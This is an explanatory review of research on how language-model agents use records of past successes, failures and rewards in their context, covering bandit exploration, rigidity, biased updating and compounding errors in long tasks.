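# How Recent Successes and Failures in Context Change the Strategy of Language-Model Agents

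## What an agent sees of its past, and how it should respond

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step, the model writes an action, such as a command to run or a change to a file. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next action. Developers use these agents to repair software, search the web and operate other programs, and one job can take hundreds of steps.

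As an agent works, it rereads a growing record of its actions and their results. An agent that can read that its first repair broke three tests has a reason to try something else. But researchers have observed agents repeating a command that had just failed, and making more mistakes once the record contained earlier ones. It is hard to establish whether such records tend to make agents overconfident, rigid or erratic, because a long record full of failures differs from a short one without any in several ways at once.

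### The agent loop

The context is all the text a model can read when it produces its next output. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the agent loop as a rule for extending it:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here Cₜ is the context at step t, aₜ is the action the model writes, oₜ is the observation that comes back, and ⊕ means "append". Almost every framework applies the rule literally, so each action enters the context word for word whether or not it worked. The pattern comes from ReAct, a 2023 design that interleaves written reasoning, actions and observations. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, still found it dominant. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compared the source code of eleven coding agents, also found this cycle to be the most common. In Mini-SWE-Agent, the simplest of the eleven, the list of messages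 grows with no limit except the model's context window.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a function that misreads dates. The agent runs the test suite, and the harness appends a report that 2 of 40 tests fail. The agent edits the function and runs the tests again, and now 5 fail. The next edit contains a typo, so the agent gets an error message instead of a test report. The third edit passes every test and the agent says it has finished, but the user rejects the change because the program is now too slow. If the task also has a numerical target, such as a running time, each new measurement is recorded too. The outcome history is the part of the context that holds these test results, errors, measurements and rejections, each next to the action that led to it.

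Commercial agents work similarly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent appends each tool's output, and later each user reply, to the existing prompt. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the server can reuse earlier computation. A failed attempt therefore stays in the prompt unaltered until the conversation passes a set length. Codex then replaces the whole input with a shorter list of items that represents it, a step called compaction.

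A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while the agent works. Observations and error messages therefore alter the next action only by altering the context, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Most of a model's training consists of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Models trained this way can also pick up a task from examples in the context, which is called in-context learning. After three worked examples, for instance, the model handles the fourth case in the same way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models repeat their own errors for the same reason they learn from examples, which is that they produce a likely completion of the context. A record of five failed edits is evidence that such edits fail, but it also contains five examples that can lead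 the model to make another edit of the same kind.

### Overconfidence, rigidity and erratic behaviour

Overconfidence is the amount by which a model's predicted success rate exceeds its actual success rate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measured it on 1,140 Python tasks by asking each model to estimate its probability of success before attempting each task, then checking how many it solved. A model that predicts 80% on average and solves 55% is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

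An agent can be willing to attempt unlikely tasks without overestimating its chances. If success earns $5 and failure costs $1, an attempt is worth making whenever the chance of success exceeds one in six, so an agent that accurately estimates its chance at 0.3 is right to try. An experimenter needs both the estimate and the decision to distinguish overestimation from willingness to take risks. Barkan and colleagues collected both in a second experiment, which offered models contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so an observer who saw only the losses might have wrongly blamed recklessness.

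Measuring how well an agent's confidence matches its success requires correct marking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models partly on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When they dropped the faulty tasks, confidence matched success noticeably better. An agent looks overconfident when it confidently solves a task but a wrong answer key marks it as failed.

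Rigidity is keeping a course of action when the evidence in the context favours changing it. A crude measure counts exact repeats. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) turns each tool call and its arguments into a short fingerprint and looks for matches among the 20 most recent calls. Its developers added the check after watching agents repeatedly request the same non-existent file. Gumaan's finer measure is the change in the log-probability of repeating an action once the record shows that it failed. It detects a tendency to repeat even when the model happens to write something different.

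Neither measure shows whether the repetition was a mistake. Running the same command again after a network timeout is sensible, and so is a third attempt at a difficult repair if the first two error messages have narrowed down the fault. In both cases, the evidence still favours persisting. A count of repeats therefore measures rigidity only when combined with some account of what the evidence favours.

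An agent is erratic if it changes strategy when the evidence does not call for it, or if it uses widely different strategies in repeated runs of the same task. To measure the second kind, Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times. They score the consistency of each task's outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 if three succeed. They also compare the frequency and order of action types across runs. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order varied a good deal more.

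An agent's results often vary when it repeats the same task. On 50 repeated tasks in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share with varying results ranged from 18.0% for a model labelled GPT-Sol to 46.0% for one labelled Sonnet. Across a wider set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five. Most of this variation may have nothing to do with earlier successes or failures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three other sources: randomness in the model's output and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and plans that differ between runs. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency even when they turned off sampling randomness where the model allowed it. Because results normally vary anyway, an experiment on outcome histories has to show more variation after one history than after another.

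Some variation is also useful. An agent that leaves a working method to test another may be exploring, which means accepting a possible loss now for information it can use later. Exploration is the central issue in bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Switching is harder to defend once past results have made clear which option is best, or on the last attempt, when the agent can no longer use what it learns.

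### How far failures should move an agent

Justified persistence and rigidity can look identical from outside, so a standard is needed for how much a few failures ought to count. Probability theory provides a simple one. Let an agent begin with a Beta(a, b) prior over an approach's success rate, which for this purpose works as if it had already seen a successes and b failures. After s further successes and f further failures, its estimate for the next attempt is

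(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

Suppose the current approach has succeeded once and failed three times, and an untried alternative is rated 0.5. An agent with no prior opinion starts from the uniform prior, Beta(1,1). Its estimate for the current approach is now (1 + 1) / (2 + 4) = 2/6, or about 0.33, so it should switch. A second agent starts from Beta(8,2), perhaps because the approach nearly always works on projects of this type. Its estimate is (8 + 1) / (10 + 4) = 9/14, or about 0.64, so it should stay. If both agents stay, only the first is being rigid, even though both have the same record.

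| Record of the current approach | Estimate from Beta(1,1) | Estimate from Beta(8,2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 success, 2 failures | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 1 success, 3 failures | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 1 success, 7 failures | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 success, 8 failures | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The first agent should have left after the second failure. The second has no reason to leave until the eighth.

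The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have a constant chance of success, which is often untrue of agents' tasks. If a command fails because a required argument is missing, the identical command will fail again, so one failure is enough reason to change it, whatever the prior. If the agent uses each error message to improve its next attempt, later attempts may be more likely to succeed than early ones, in which case a simple count is too pessimistic. Comparing the estimates also shows only which option is better for the next attempt. When many attempts remain, it can be worth trying an alternative estimated at 0.5 over a current approach estimated at 0.64, because the alternative may turn out to be much better than its estimate. There is less reason to try it if switching takes a lot of effort.

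A more practical difficulty is that the experimenter doesn't know the model's prior. Good designs use tasks where the prior matters less. Barkan and colleagues selected contracts so that each model could solve half of them, which makes 0.5 the correct average prediction. Gumaan used calls that were certain to fail again, so no prior could justify repeating one exactly.

### Four explanations for a change after failure

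An agent's work could deteriorate after a run of failures for at least four reasons. The most obvious is that the failures caused the decline because the agent saw them and responded badly.

One possible explanation is the length of the record, since failed steps take up context. Anthropic's *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, a guide for developers, describes how models recall information less accurately as the context grows, well before it is full. If this explanation is right, a long run of successes would do the same damage.

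Differences in task difficulty can also make it look as if past results affect later ones, because a hard task is still hard on the next attempt. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.8 on every attempt, half are hard, with a rate of 0.2, and past attempts have no influence. After one success, the next attempt on the same task succeeds 68% of the time. After one failure, it succeeds 32% of the time. This 36-point gap comes entirely from the difference in difficulty, since four in five tasks with a failed first attempt are hard.

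The last is imitation. The record contains the agent's own earlier text, and a model that continues patterns may produce more of the same whether or not it worked. A failed command would then be as likely to reappear as a successful one.

Records of ordinary work rarely separate these four explanations. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of software agents in which long conversations were associated with rereading files, writing redundant summaries and repeating tool calls that had already failed. All four explanations fit this result, because the conversations were long, the tasks may have been hard, and the failed calls were in the context for the agent to copy.

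### What a planted history can separate

Experimenters avoid the problem by using a planted history. They edit the record, for example so that it contains a chosen share of errors, and then let the model continue from it. Because the experimenters set the share of errors, it does not depend on how hard the task is, and the effect of past errors can be separated from the effect of difficulty.

Sinha and colleagues provide the clearest case. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The experimenters then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history of their own and measured accuracy at turn 100. When that history contained no errors, any drop in accuracy from turn 1 could be attributed to its length. Histories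 of the same length with more errors reduced accuracy further, an effect the researchers named self-conditioning. Every turn requires the same lookup and addition, and an answer counts as correct if it updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

The edited record contains wrong totals but doesn't mark them as wrong, so a model could be copying an error-prone style or reacting to signs of its own unreliability, and this design can't distinguish the two. Gumaan's experiment is designed to separate the effect of imitation from the effect of the outcome. It keeps the same call in the record and follows it with an error message, a report of success, or a neutral acknowledgement that the call was received. Comparing no call with a call and a neutral reply gives the effect of having the text there to copy, and comparing the neutral reply with the error message gives the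 effect of the failure. Every model sees the same faulty calls, made by small fixed alterations such as dropping an argument, because larger models' own mistakes would be rarer and come from harder cases.

In a related design, *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) varied only what the search tool returned during a live run, which was faithful passages, misleading passages or nothing useful. The prompt, the available actions and the method of producing text stayed fixed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several pages, the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with faithful passages, 22.3 with nothing useful and 4.7 with misleading passages. Misleading passages therefore left the model worse off than having no evidence, which a comparison with faithful passages alone could not have shown. The search results contain no assessment of the agent's work,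 so the experiment shows how heavily agents rely on the observations they receive but does not test how they respond to failure as such.

Experiments with planted histories assume that a model treats the inserted text as its own past, which is only partly safe for recent models. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, identified inserted answers that went against its usual preferences in 9 to 35% of cases, with no false alarms. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful coding records as their own than failed ones. A model that disowns planted failures may react to them less than it would to real ones. Models almost never mentioned the insertion unprompted, though they sometimes silently reverted to their usual answer.

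The method also requires tasks in which someone can mark every step right or wrong, such as running sums. Sinha and colleagues concede that the correctness of a single step in web searches and shopping tasks is a matter of judgement. If experimenters cannot mark the steps, they cannot set the error rate.

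## Learning from rewards shown in the context

Bandit problems let experimenters grade every choice an agent makes. The options are called arms, after the lever of a slot machine, and each gives rewards at a fixed rate that the agent doesn't know. The agent sees only the reward from the arm it picked. Because experimenters set the rates, they can calculate which arm looks best from the rewards so far in any round and how much reward a poor choice loses.

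### Regret and exploration

The alternative to exploring is exploiting, which means picking the arm with the best record so far. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, measure the cost of a poor balance by regret, which is the expected reward from always picking the best arm minus the expected reward from the agent's own picks:

regret = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

Here μ* is the average payout of the best arm, μ(aₜ) is the average payout of the arm picked in round t, and the sum runs over all rounds. An agent that spends 100 rounds on an arm paying 0.4 on average when the best arm pays 0.6 has a regret of 20. Some regret is unavoidable because the agent has to try arms to learn about them, but under a good method the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

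The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, achieves this by giving a bonus to arms with few trials. In each round it picks the arm with the highest score:

score(a) = m(a) + α √(ln t / N(a))

Here m(a) is the arm's average reward so far, N(a) is the number of times the agent has picked it, t is the number of rounds played, and α sets the amount of exploration. Suppose that after 20 rounds arm A has given a reward in 8 of 16 picks and arm B in 1 of 4. With α = 1, A scores 0.50 + 0.43 = 0.93 and B scores 0.25 + 0.87 = 1.12, so the rule selects B even though A's average is twice as high. If B then gives no reward on the next two picks, its score falls to 0.88 while A's rises to 0.94, and the rule selects A again.

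A greedy agent tries each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the best average. It can settle permanently on a worse arm. Suppose the best of five arms pays 60% of the time and the others pay 40%. If the best arm pays nothing on its one trial and any other arm pays, the agent never tries the best arm again, because that arm's average stays at zero while the average of an arm that has paid stays above zero. The chance of this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35%. The agent uses its whole record but never collects the evidence that would correct it.

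### What models learn from a list of rewards

When a language model plays a bandit problem, the prompt records its past choices and their rewards as text. In one of Nie and colleagues' tasks, the model acts as a fashion assistant for an online shop. The prompt names five items and lists six past recommendations, in lines such as "Opulent Oasis Overcoat, reward 1". The overcoat was recommended twice and succeeded once. A jacket succeeded in its only trial, and the other three items each failed in theirs. To choose the next item well, the model has to work out each item's average reward and take into account that a single trial is weak evidence.

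In-context reinforcement learning means improving choices from rewards shown in the context, without changing the model's weights. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* using Banking77, a collection of customers' messages to a bank in 77 categories. The model guessed the category of each message, and a program marked the guess right or wrong but never revealed the correct category after a wrong one. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Almost all of the gain disappeared when the researchers removed or inverted the rewards, so the messages alone had not taught the model much.

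That result came from a version of the method that hid the failures. When the context included every past guess, the models did not learn effectively. They learned well when the program kept only the correct guesses, and most steadily when it showed a new random tenth of those each time. Showing the failures was worse than leaving them out, and a likely reason is that each one paired a message with a wrong category, which the model could imitate. A wrong guess also carries little information here, since it rules out only one category in 77, but that can't explain why the failures did harm. In the successful version, the model had to produce correct guesses but never had to interpret a failure, because the program had already removed them. The method was also expensive. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, found that simple numerical bandit algorithms, working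 on texts converted to vectors, generally matched or beat methods built on language models at a fraction of the cost. The exceptions included some synthetic tasks where the reward depended on the meaning of the text.

The models did less well at exploring. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the five-armed problem described above and counted the runs in which a model never picked the best arm after some early round. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of its 500-round runs. Only GPT-4 with one particular prompt explored reliably. The prompt included a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each arm's count and average in place of the raw list. In a follow-up with 40 runs of 200 rounds, GPT-4 with this prompt never picked the best arm in the second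 half in 3% of runs. The figure rose to 12% when the researchers put the raw list back.

Some of their prompts produced the opposite failure. When asked for a probability for each arm instead of a single choice, GPT-4 spread its picks almost evenly until the end, even when the record clearly favored one arm. The answer format could therefore change whether the same model settled too early or failed to settle at all. Settling early did not always reduce the reward. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a slightly higher median reward than UCB, though on only ten runs. A model that settles early on the right arm avoids losing reward to exploration, while the loss from settling on a wrong arm grows with the length of the task.

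Nie and colleagues followed Gemini 1.5 Flash for longer. The model had picked the best arm 9.3% of the time after 100 rounds and 10.7% after 1,000, so another 900 rewards barely changed its behaviour. UCB rose from 32.7% to 65.0% on the same problems. The researchers then gave the model both parts of each arm's UCB score, so it only had to add two numbers for each arm and pick the largest total. Its figure after 1,000 rounds rose to only 16.8%, so difficulty with averages can't have been the main obstacle.

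### Greediness, frequency bias and the knowing-doing gap

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of such failures in three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models chose among coloured buttons for 50 steps and saw a record with entries such as "Step=0 Action=green Reward=0.3".

The most widespread problem was greediness, or favouring the best button among the few already tried. When the models had ten buttons and wrote a short reasoning before each choice, the smallest tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Most of this exploration happened in the first ten steps. Without written reasoning, all three sizes tried only about a quarter of the buttons. With twenty buttons, even the larger models left more than half untried.

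To test whether the models were following the rewards or just repeating what they saw, Schmied and colleagues gave them histories of random choices in which the last action was repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model became more certain of the repeated button the more often it appeared, and picked it up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The researchers call this frequency bias and suspect that it comes from training models to predict text. It resembles the way agents copy their own earlier responses on longer tasks. The 27-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent button only 14% of the time and became less certain as the repetitions increased. It mostly chose the button with the best rewards so far, so it used the rewards better but still explored little.

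The largest model also often failed to follow the right rule after stating it. The researchers asked it to write out the UCB rule, calculate every button's score and then act on the result. Its working identified the correct button in 87% of cases. Even then, the model usually chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's results section reports that 58% of choices were greedy in this way and 21% were correct, but its introduction gives the greedy share as 64%. An agent's written plan is therefore weak evidence of what it will do next, at least for a model of this size.

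Making the models try every button once at the start helped more than any other change. With this change, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB's performance, so it could use the evidence well enough when the program handled the initial exploration.

Schmied and colleagues also fine-tuned the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, adjusting the weights so that reasoning followed by high rewards became more likely. The 2-billion-parameter model's coverage of the buttons fell at first, but after 30,000 updates it had risen by 12 percentage points. In records with up to ten repetitions, the share of choices that went to the most frequent button dropped from 70% to 35%, but the bias remained strong with many repetitions. Training on reward alone also gives a model little reason to try actions that may earn no reward. When the researchers added a bonus of 1 for trying each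 untried button during training, coverage rose from 50% to 70%.

### Unequal weight for good and bad news

A model can also see all the rewards and give some of them too much weight. Psychologists study this in people with a simple learning rule. The learner holds a value V for each option, and after a reward r it updates that value:

V becomes V + a(r − V)

The surprise is r − V, the difference between the new reward r and the current value V. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how far V moves towards r. To allow for bias, researchers fit one learning rate for when r is above V and another for when r is below V.

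*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) fitted this rule to the choices of Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. In the main task, the model visited four casinos, each with two slot machines, and saw a list of its past winnings. The fitted learning rate was 0.87 for outcomes better than expected and 0.10 for outcomes worse than expected. Suppose an option starts at V = 0.5, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A first win raises the value to 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.935. A loss then lowers it only to 0.935 − 0.10 × 0.935, or about 0.84.

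| Record | Rates of 0.87 and 0.10 | One rate of 0.30 | Estimate from Beta(1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 1 win, then 1 loss | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1 win, then 3 losses | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1 win, then 6 losses | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

With a single rate of any size, one loss after one win brings the value below its starting point, but with Claude's two rates it takes six losses. If an untried machine also starts at 0.5, the biased learner stays with the first machine through five losses in a row.

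When the prompt also showed what the other machine would have paid, the asymmetry reversed for that machine. Claude gave more weight to bad news than to good news about the machine it had not chosen. For both machines, it learned most from outcomes that supported its choice, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt attributed the choice to someone else. A model may therefore weigh a planted history more evenly if it doesn't treat the choices in it as its own.

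People show the same pattern in a milder form, and so did small agents that Schubert and colleagues trained from scratch to earn as much as possible on these tasks. This suggests that some asymmetry can be a good strategy. The fitted rates also have more than one interpretation, because a model that tends to repeat its last choice whatever the result will appear to give less weight to bad results.

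Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, also found unequal learning rates in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral, averaging 0.48 for confirming outcomes and 0.17 for disconfirming ones. They mainly studied relative-value bias, a tendency to judge an option by comparing it with the options shown alongside it instead of by its own payout. In one task, machines with average payouts of $15 and $18 always appeared together during training, as did machines paying $21 and $24, and so on up to $36. The models then had to choose between machines from different pairs. A learner with this bias prefers the $18 machine to the $21 machine, because the $18 machine usually paid more than the one it was paired with and the $21 machine usually paid less.

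In this test, an agent with no bias would pick the machine that ranked higher in its original pair 62.5% of the time. The four models did so 72.1% of the time on average, and 92.6% when the prompt explicitly compared the two payouts in each round. Across all five tasks, adding these comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it on new pairings from 77.1% to 73.4%. A coding agent that only notes whether each attempt beat the last might have similar trouble comparing attempts from different parts of a job, though this extrapolates from slot machines. In earlier work by the same group, the bias almost vanished when the prompt told models to estimate each machine's expected payout before choosing.

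Biases of this kind depend on the task and the model. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models on the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which some decks lose money in the long run. The models beat human players, and they had higher fitted learning rates and made more deterministic choices. All except the GPT models also reacted more strongly to penalties than people did, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to discount bad news.

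### When an early win decides the rest

If an agent gives much more weight to successes than to failures, one lucky reward at the start could determine its choices for the rest of a task. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, ran a test that comes close to isolating this effect. They told DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 to search for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, so neither was better in the long run. Each model completed 200 runs of 100 trips.

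At temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in the output, each model made at least 80 of its 100 trips to a single planet in at least 90% of its runs. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 9% of the time. The models nearly always started with X, but many runs settled on Y, so a fixed preference for X doesn't explain the result. Gemini-2.5, for example, made 61% of its trips to X. With so little randomness in the output, the runs differed mainly in when each planet gave a reward, so early luck probably decided where most of them ended up.

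This is rigidity by the standard set out earlier. Suppose planet X has given a reward on 5 of 20 trips and planet Y gave none on its only trip. An agent with a Beta(1,1) prior would estimate the chance of reward as 6/22, or 0.27, for X and 1/3, or 0.33, for Y. It should go back to Y, especially with 79 trips left. Staying with X did not reduce the models' expected rewards, but only because the two planets happened to be equally rewarding.

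In a second condition, X gave gold 75% of the time and Y 25%. At their better settings, the models found gold on 73 or 74 trips out of 100, while always choosing X would have averaged 75. But they also tended to try X first, so they had little chance to get stuck on the worse planet. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tests a setting where models could get stuck on the worse option. An agent handed each of 50 tasks to one of two other agents, one of which was better at them. Over 30 runs, the models usually committed to one partner within the first few rounds and kept it to the end. In many runs they chose the weaker partner, while UCB mostly found the better one.

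More randomness made Gemini-2.5 erratic instead of rigid, but didn't help it explore more sensibly. When Wang and colleagues raised the temperature to its highest setting in the second condition, the model switched after 51% of its losses and 32% of its wins, and its gold finds fell from 74 to 50.

Wang and colleagues explain the rigidity by slow learning combined with almost deterministic choice. Their fit only partly supports this. They capped the parameter for determinism at 5, and nearly every fit reached the cap. At 5, a model that values X at 0.25 and Y at zero would pick X about 78% of the time, yet the real models repeated their choice after more than 90% of losses when both planets were equal. Something else must have added to their persistence, perhaps a simple tendency to repeat the previous answer.

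The researchers also limited each answer to a single token, so the models could not write out their reasoning. *TextBandit* (2025) has the same limitation. It tested small open models without written reasoning, and they tended to keep choosing whichever option they had first picked at random. Qwen3-4B still found the best option 89.2% of the time, while the larger Qwen3-8B found it 37.5% of the time, perhaps because it kept trying to reason when the task required a brief answer. Instructions also matter. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models given only a general goal and no instruction to explore often committed early to worse options.

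### Whether written reasoning solves the problem

Extended reasoning helps models interpret evidence much more than it helps them decide what evidence to collect. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated these two skills with a game of four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the one it believes is biased. Only the final answer counts, so pressing a button gives the player information but no reward.

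The researchers could therefore calculate how much success each player lost through poor sampling and how much through poor use of the samples. Across eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, reasoning cut the loss from poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor sampling by 3.0. Several reasoning models used evidence at least as well as people, but every model sampled worse than people, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one of the 36 test conditions. The human players named the right button in about 61% of games, about the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini, while perfect play would have reached 67.8%.

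The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing whichever available button currently looks most likely to be the biased one, so greediness can't explain the poor sampling. GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost independently of what it had seen. By the end of the longest games, its final answer had a 52% chance of being right on average, given the evidence. With extended reasoning, this rose to 80%. The same weakness can thus make an agent commit too early in a bandit problem and search aimlessly in another task, and both leave it with poorer evidence than it could have had. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may sample better.

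Models can use rewards to do well on open-ended tasks when the prompt organises their search. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After each attempt, GPT-4.1 itself used a separate prompt to score each step from 0 to 3, and the program added the attempt and its scores to the context. Within 50 attempts, the model had solved 90% of the problems at least once. Picking the best of a set of independent attempts solved 49%, even though the researchers used the true answers to pick it. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own work in writing and revises it, solved 47%.

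Performance fell when the researchers set all the scores to zero, and also when they kept only the last three attempts in the context. A long record that included failures therefore helped GPT-4.1, whereas failures had stopped the smaller models tested by Monea and colleagues from learning. The two studies differed in feedback as well as model size. A score for each step can show which part of a failed attempt was promising, but a model told only that its answer is "wrong" doesn't learn which of the other 76 categories to try.

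Some of the exploration also came from the prompt, which alternated between instructions to give an answer unlike all the earlier ones and instructions to give the best answer in light of the scores. When the model could choose between these two, the success rate was 84%, still far above the other methods. So GPT-4.1 could decide for itself when to explore, at least once the prompt had presented exploring as an option.

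Numerical rewards had no clear advantage over Self-Refine for a model that already reasons at length. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode solved 66.6% unaided, 80.0% with scored attempts in its context and 83.3% with Self-Refine. The last two results differ by one problem out of 30.

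## How earlier errors raise the rate of later errors

An agent that makes a poor choice in a bandit problem loses some reward and keeps playing. In many longer tasks, a single wrong step can spoil the result, so it matters how many steps an agent can take before it makes a mistake, and whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

### The constant-error model

The simplest estimate assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance of completing t steps without an error is then pᵗ. Setting pᵗ equal to s and solving for t gives the number of steps an agent completes with probability s:

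t = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, the number of steps an agent can complete without an error with probability s = 0.5 is ln(s)/ln(p) = −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69. With p = 0.999, it is about 693. If the agent has to finish without an error 90% of the time, it can complete only about 10 steps at p = 0.99 and 105 at p = 0.999. Sinha and colleagues derive this formula and use it to argue that small gains on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single questions, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

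The formula fails if errors affect later steps. Suppose an agent's error rate is 1% when its record contains no errors and rises by one percentage point with each error. The table compares this agent with one whose error rate stays at 1%.

| Steps | Chance of no errors (both agents) | Expected errors, constant rate | Expected errors, rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 13% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
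| 300 | 5% | 3.0 | 18.8 |

If two agents start with the same error rate and only one agent's rate rises after its first error, both have the same chance of a flawless run. The rise matters for agents that can recover from errors, for instance by repairing a bug they introduced earlier, because they have to fix errors faster than they make new ones. It also makes the initial error rate harder to estimate. A researcher who averages accuracy over all the steps of long runs includes the steps that follow errors, and so predicts too few flawless runs.

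Errors cluster in ordinary records. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examined reasoning traces and found an error rate of 3.1% for steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% for steps that followed a wrong one, which is 2.87 times as high. Gumaan describes a model that Yang (2026) fitted to results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. In this model, the error rate is 7.1 times as high when the context still contains a failed attempt. Treating three attempts as independent would overstate the chance that at least one succeeds by 17.4 percentage points.

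Both ratios could reflect differences in task difficulty, so they don't show that errors cause further errors. In the reasoning traces, errors also became more common at greater depth, which would make them cluster even if earlier errors had no effect on later ones.

A wrong result can also make later results wrong without making the agent more likely to make new mistakes. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, uses the term "cascade error" for a correct step that builds on a wrong earlier result. Errors specific to long tasks accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and a larger share for some other models, and cascade errors were the most common of these. An experiment on error rates therefore has to score each step by whether it is correct given the earlier results it uses.

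### Self-conditioning in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task meets this requirement because it scores each update regardless of whether the previous total was right. They first let Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters do the task undisturbed, without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of flawless runs fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. The models could look up words or add two numbers almost perfectly over many turns, so the arithmetic did not cause the decline. They struggled when they also had to keep a running total.

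The planted histories showed that this decline had two causes. One was long-context degradation, an effect of length that left accuracy at turn 100 below its starting level even after an error-free history. The other was self-conditioning, which lowered accuracy further as the share of planted errors rose.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, but they were no better at handling errors in it. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but became less accurate with more planted errors. Larger models are better at continuing the pattern in the context, which may be why size alone does not prevent this decline.

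The running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of them. They judged that self-conditioning might explain about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). Imitation or a hard task could produce the same behaviour, so these cases are weaker evidence than the running sum.

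*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that a wrong value can make later answers wrong without raising the rate of new errors. Serval had Qwen3-8B process a ledger without written reasoning and include a count of the records so far in every answer. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 undisturbed steps. Serval then changed one past answer to make its count 10 too high. After another 16 to 20 steps, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. The model had kept correctly adding 1 to a wrong number, so the running-sum study's scoring would have marked those steps as correct.

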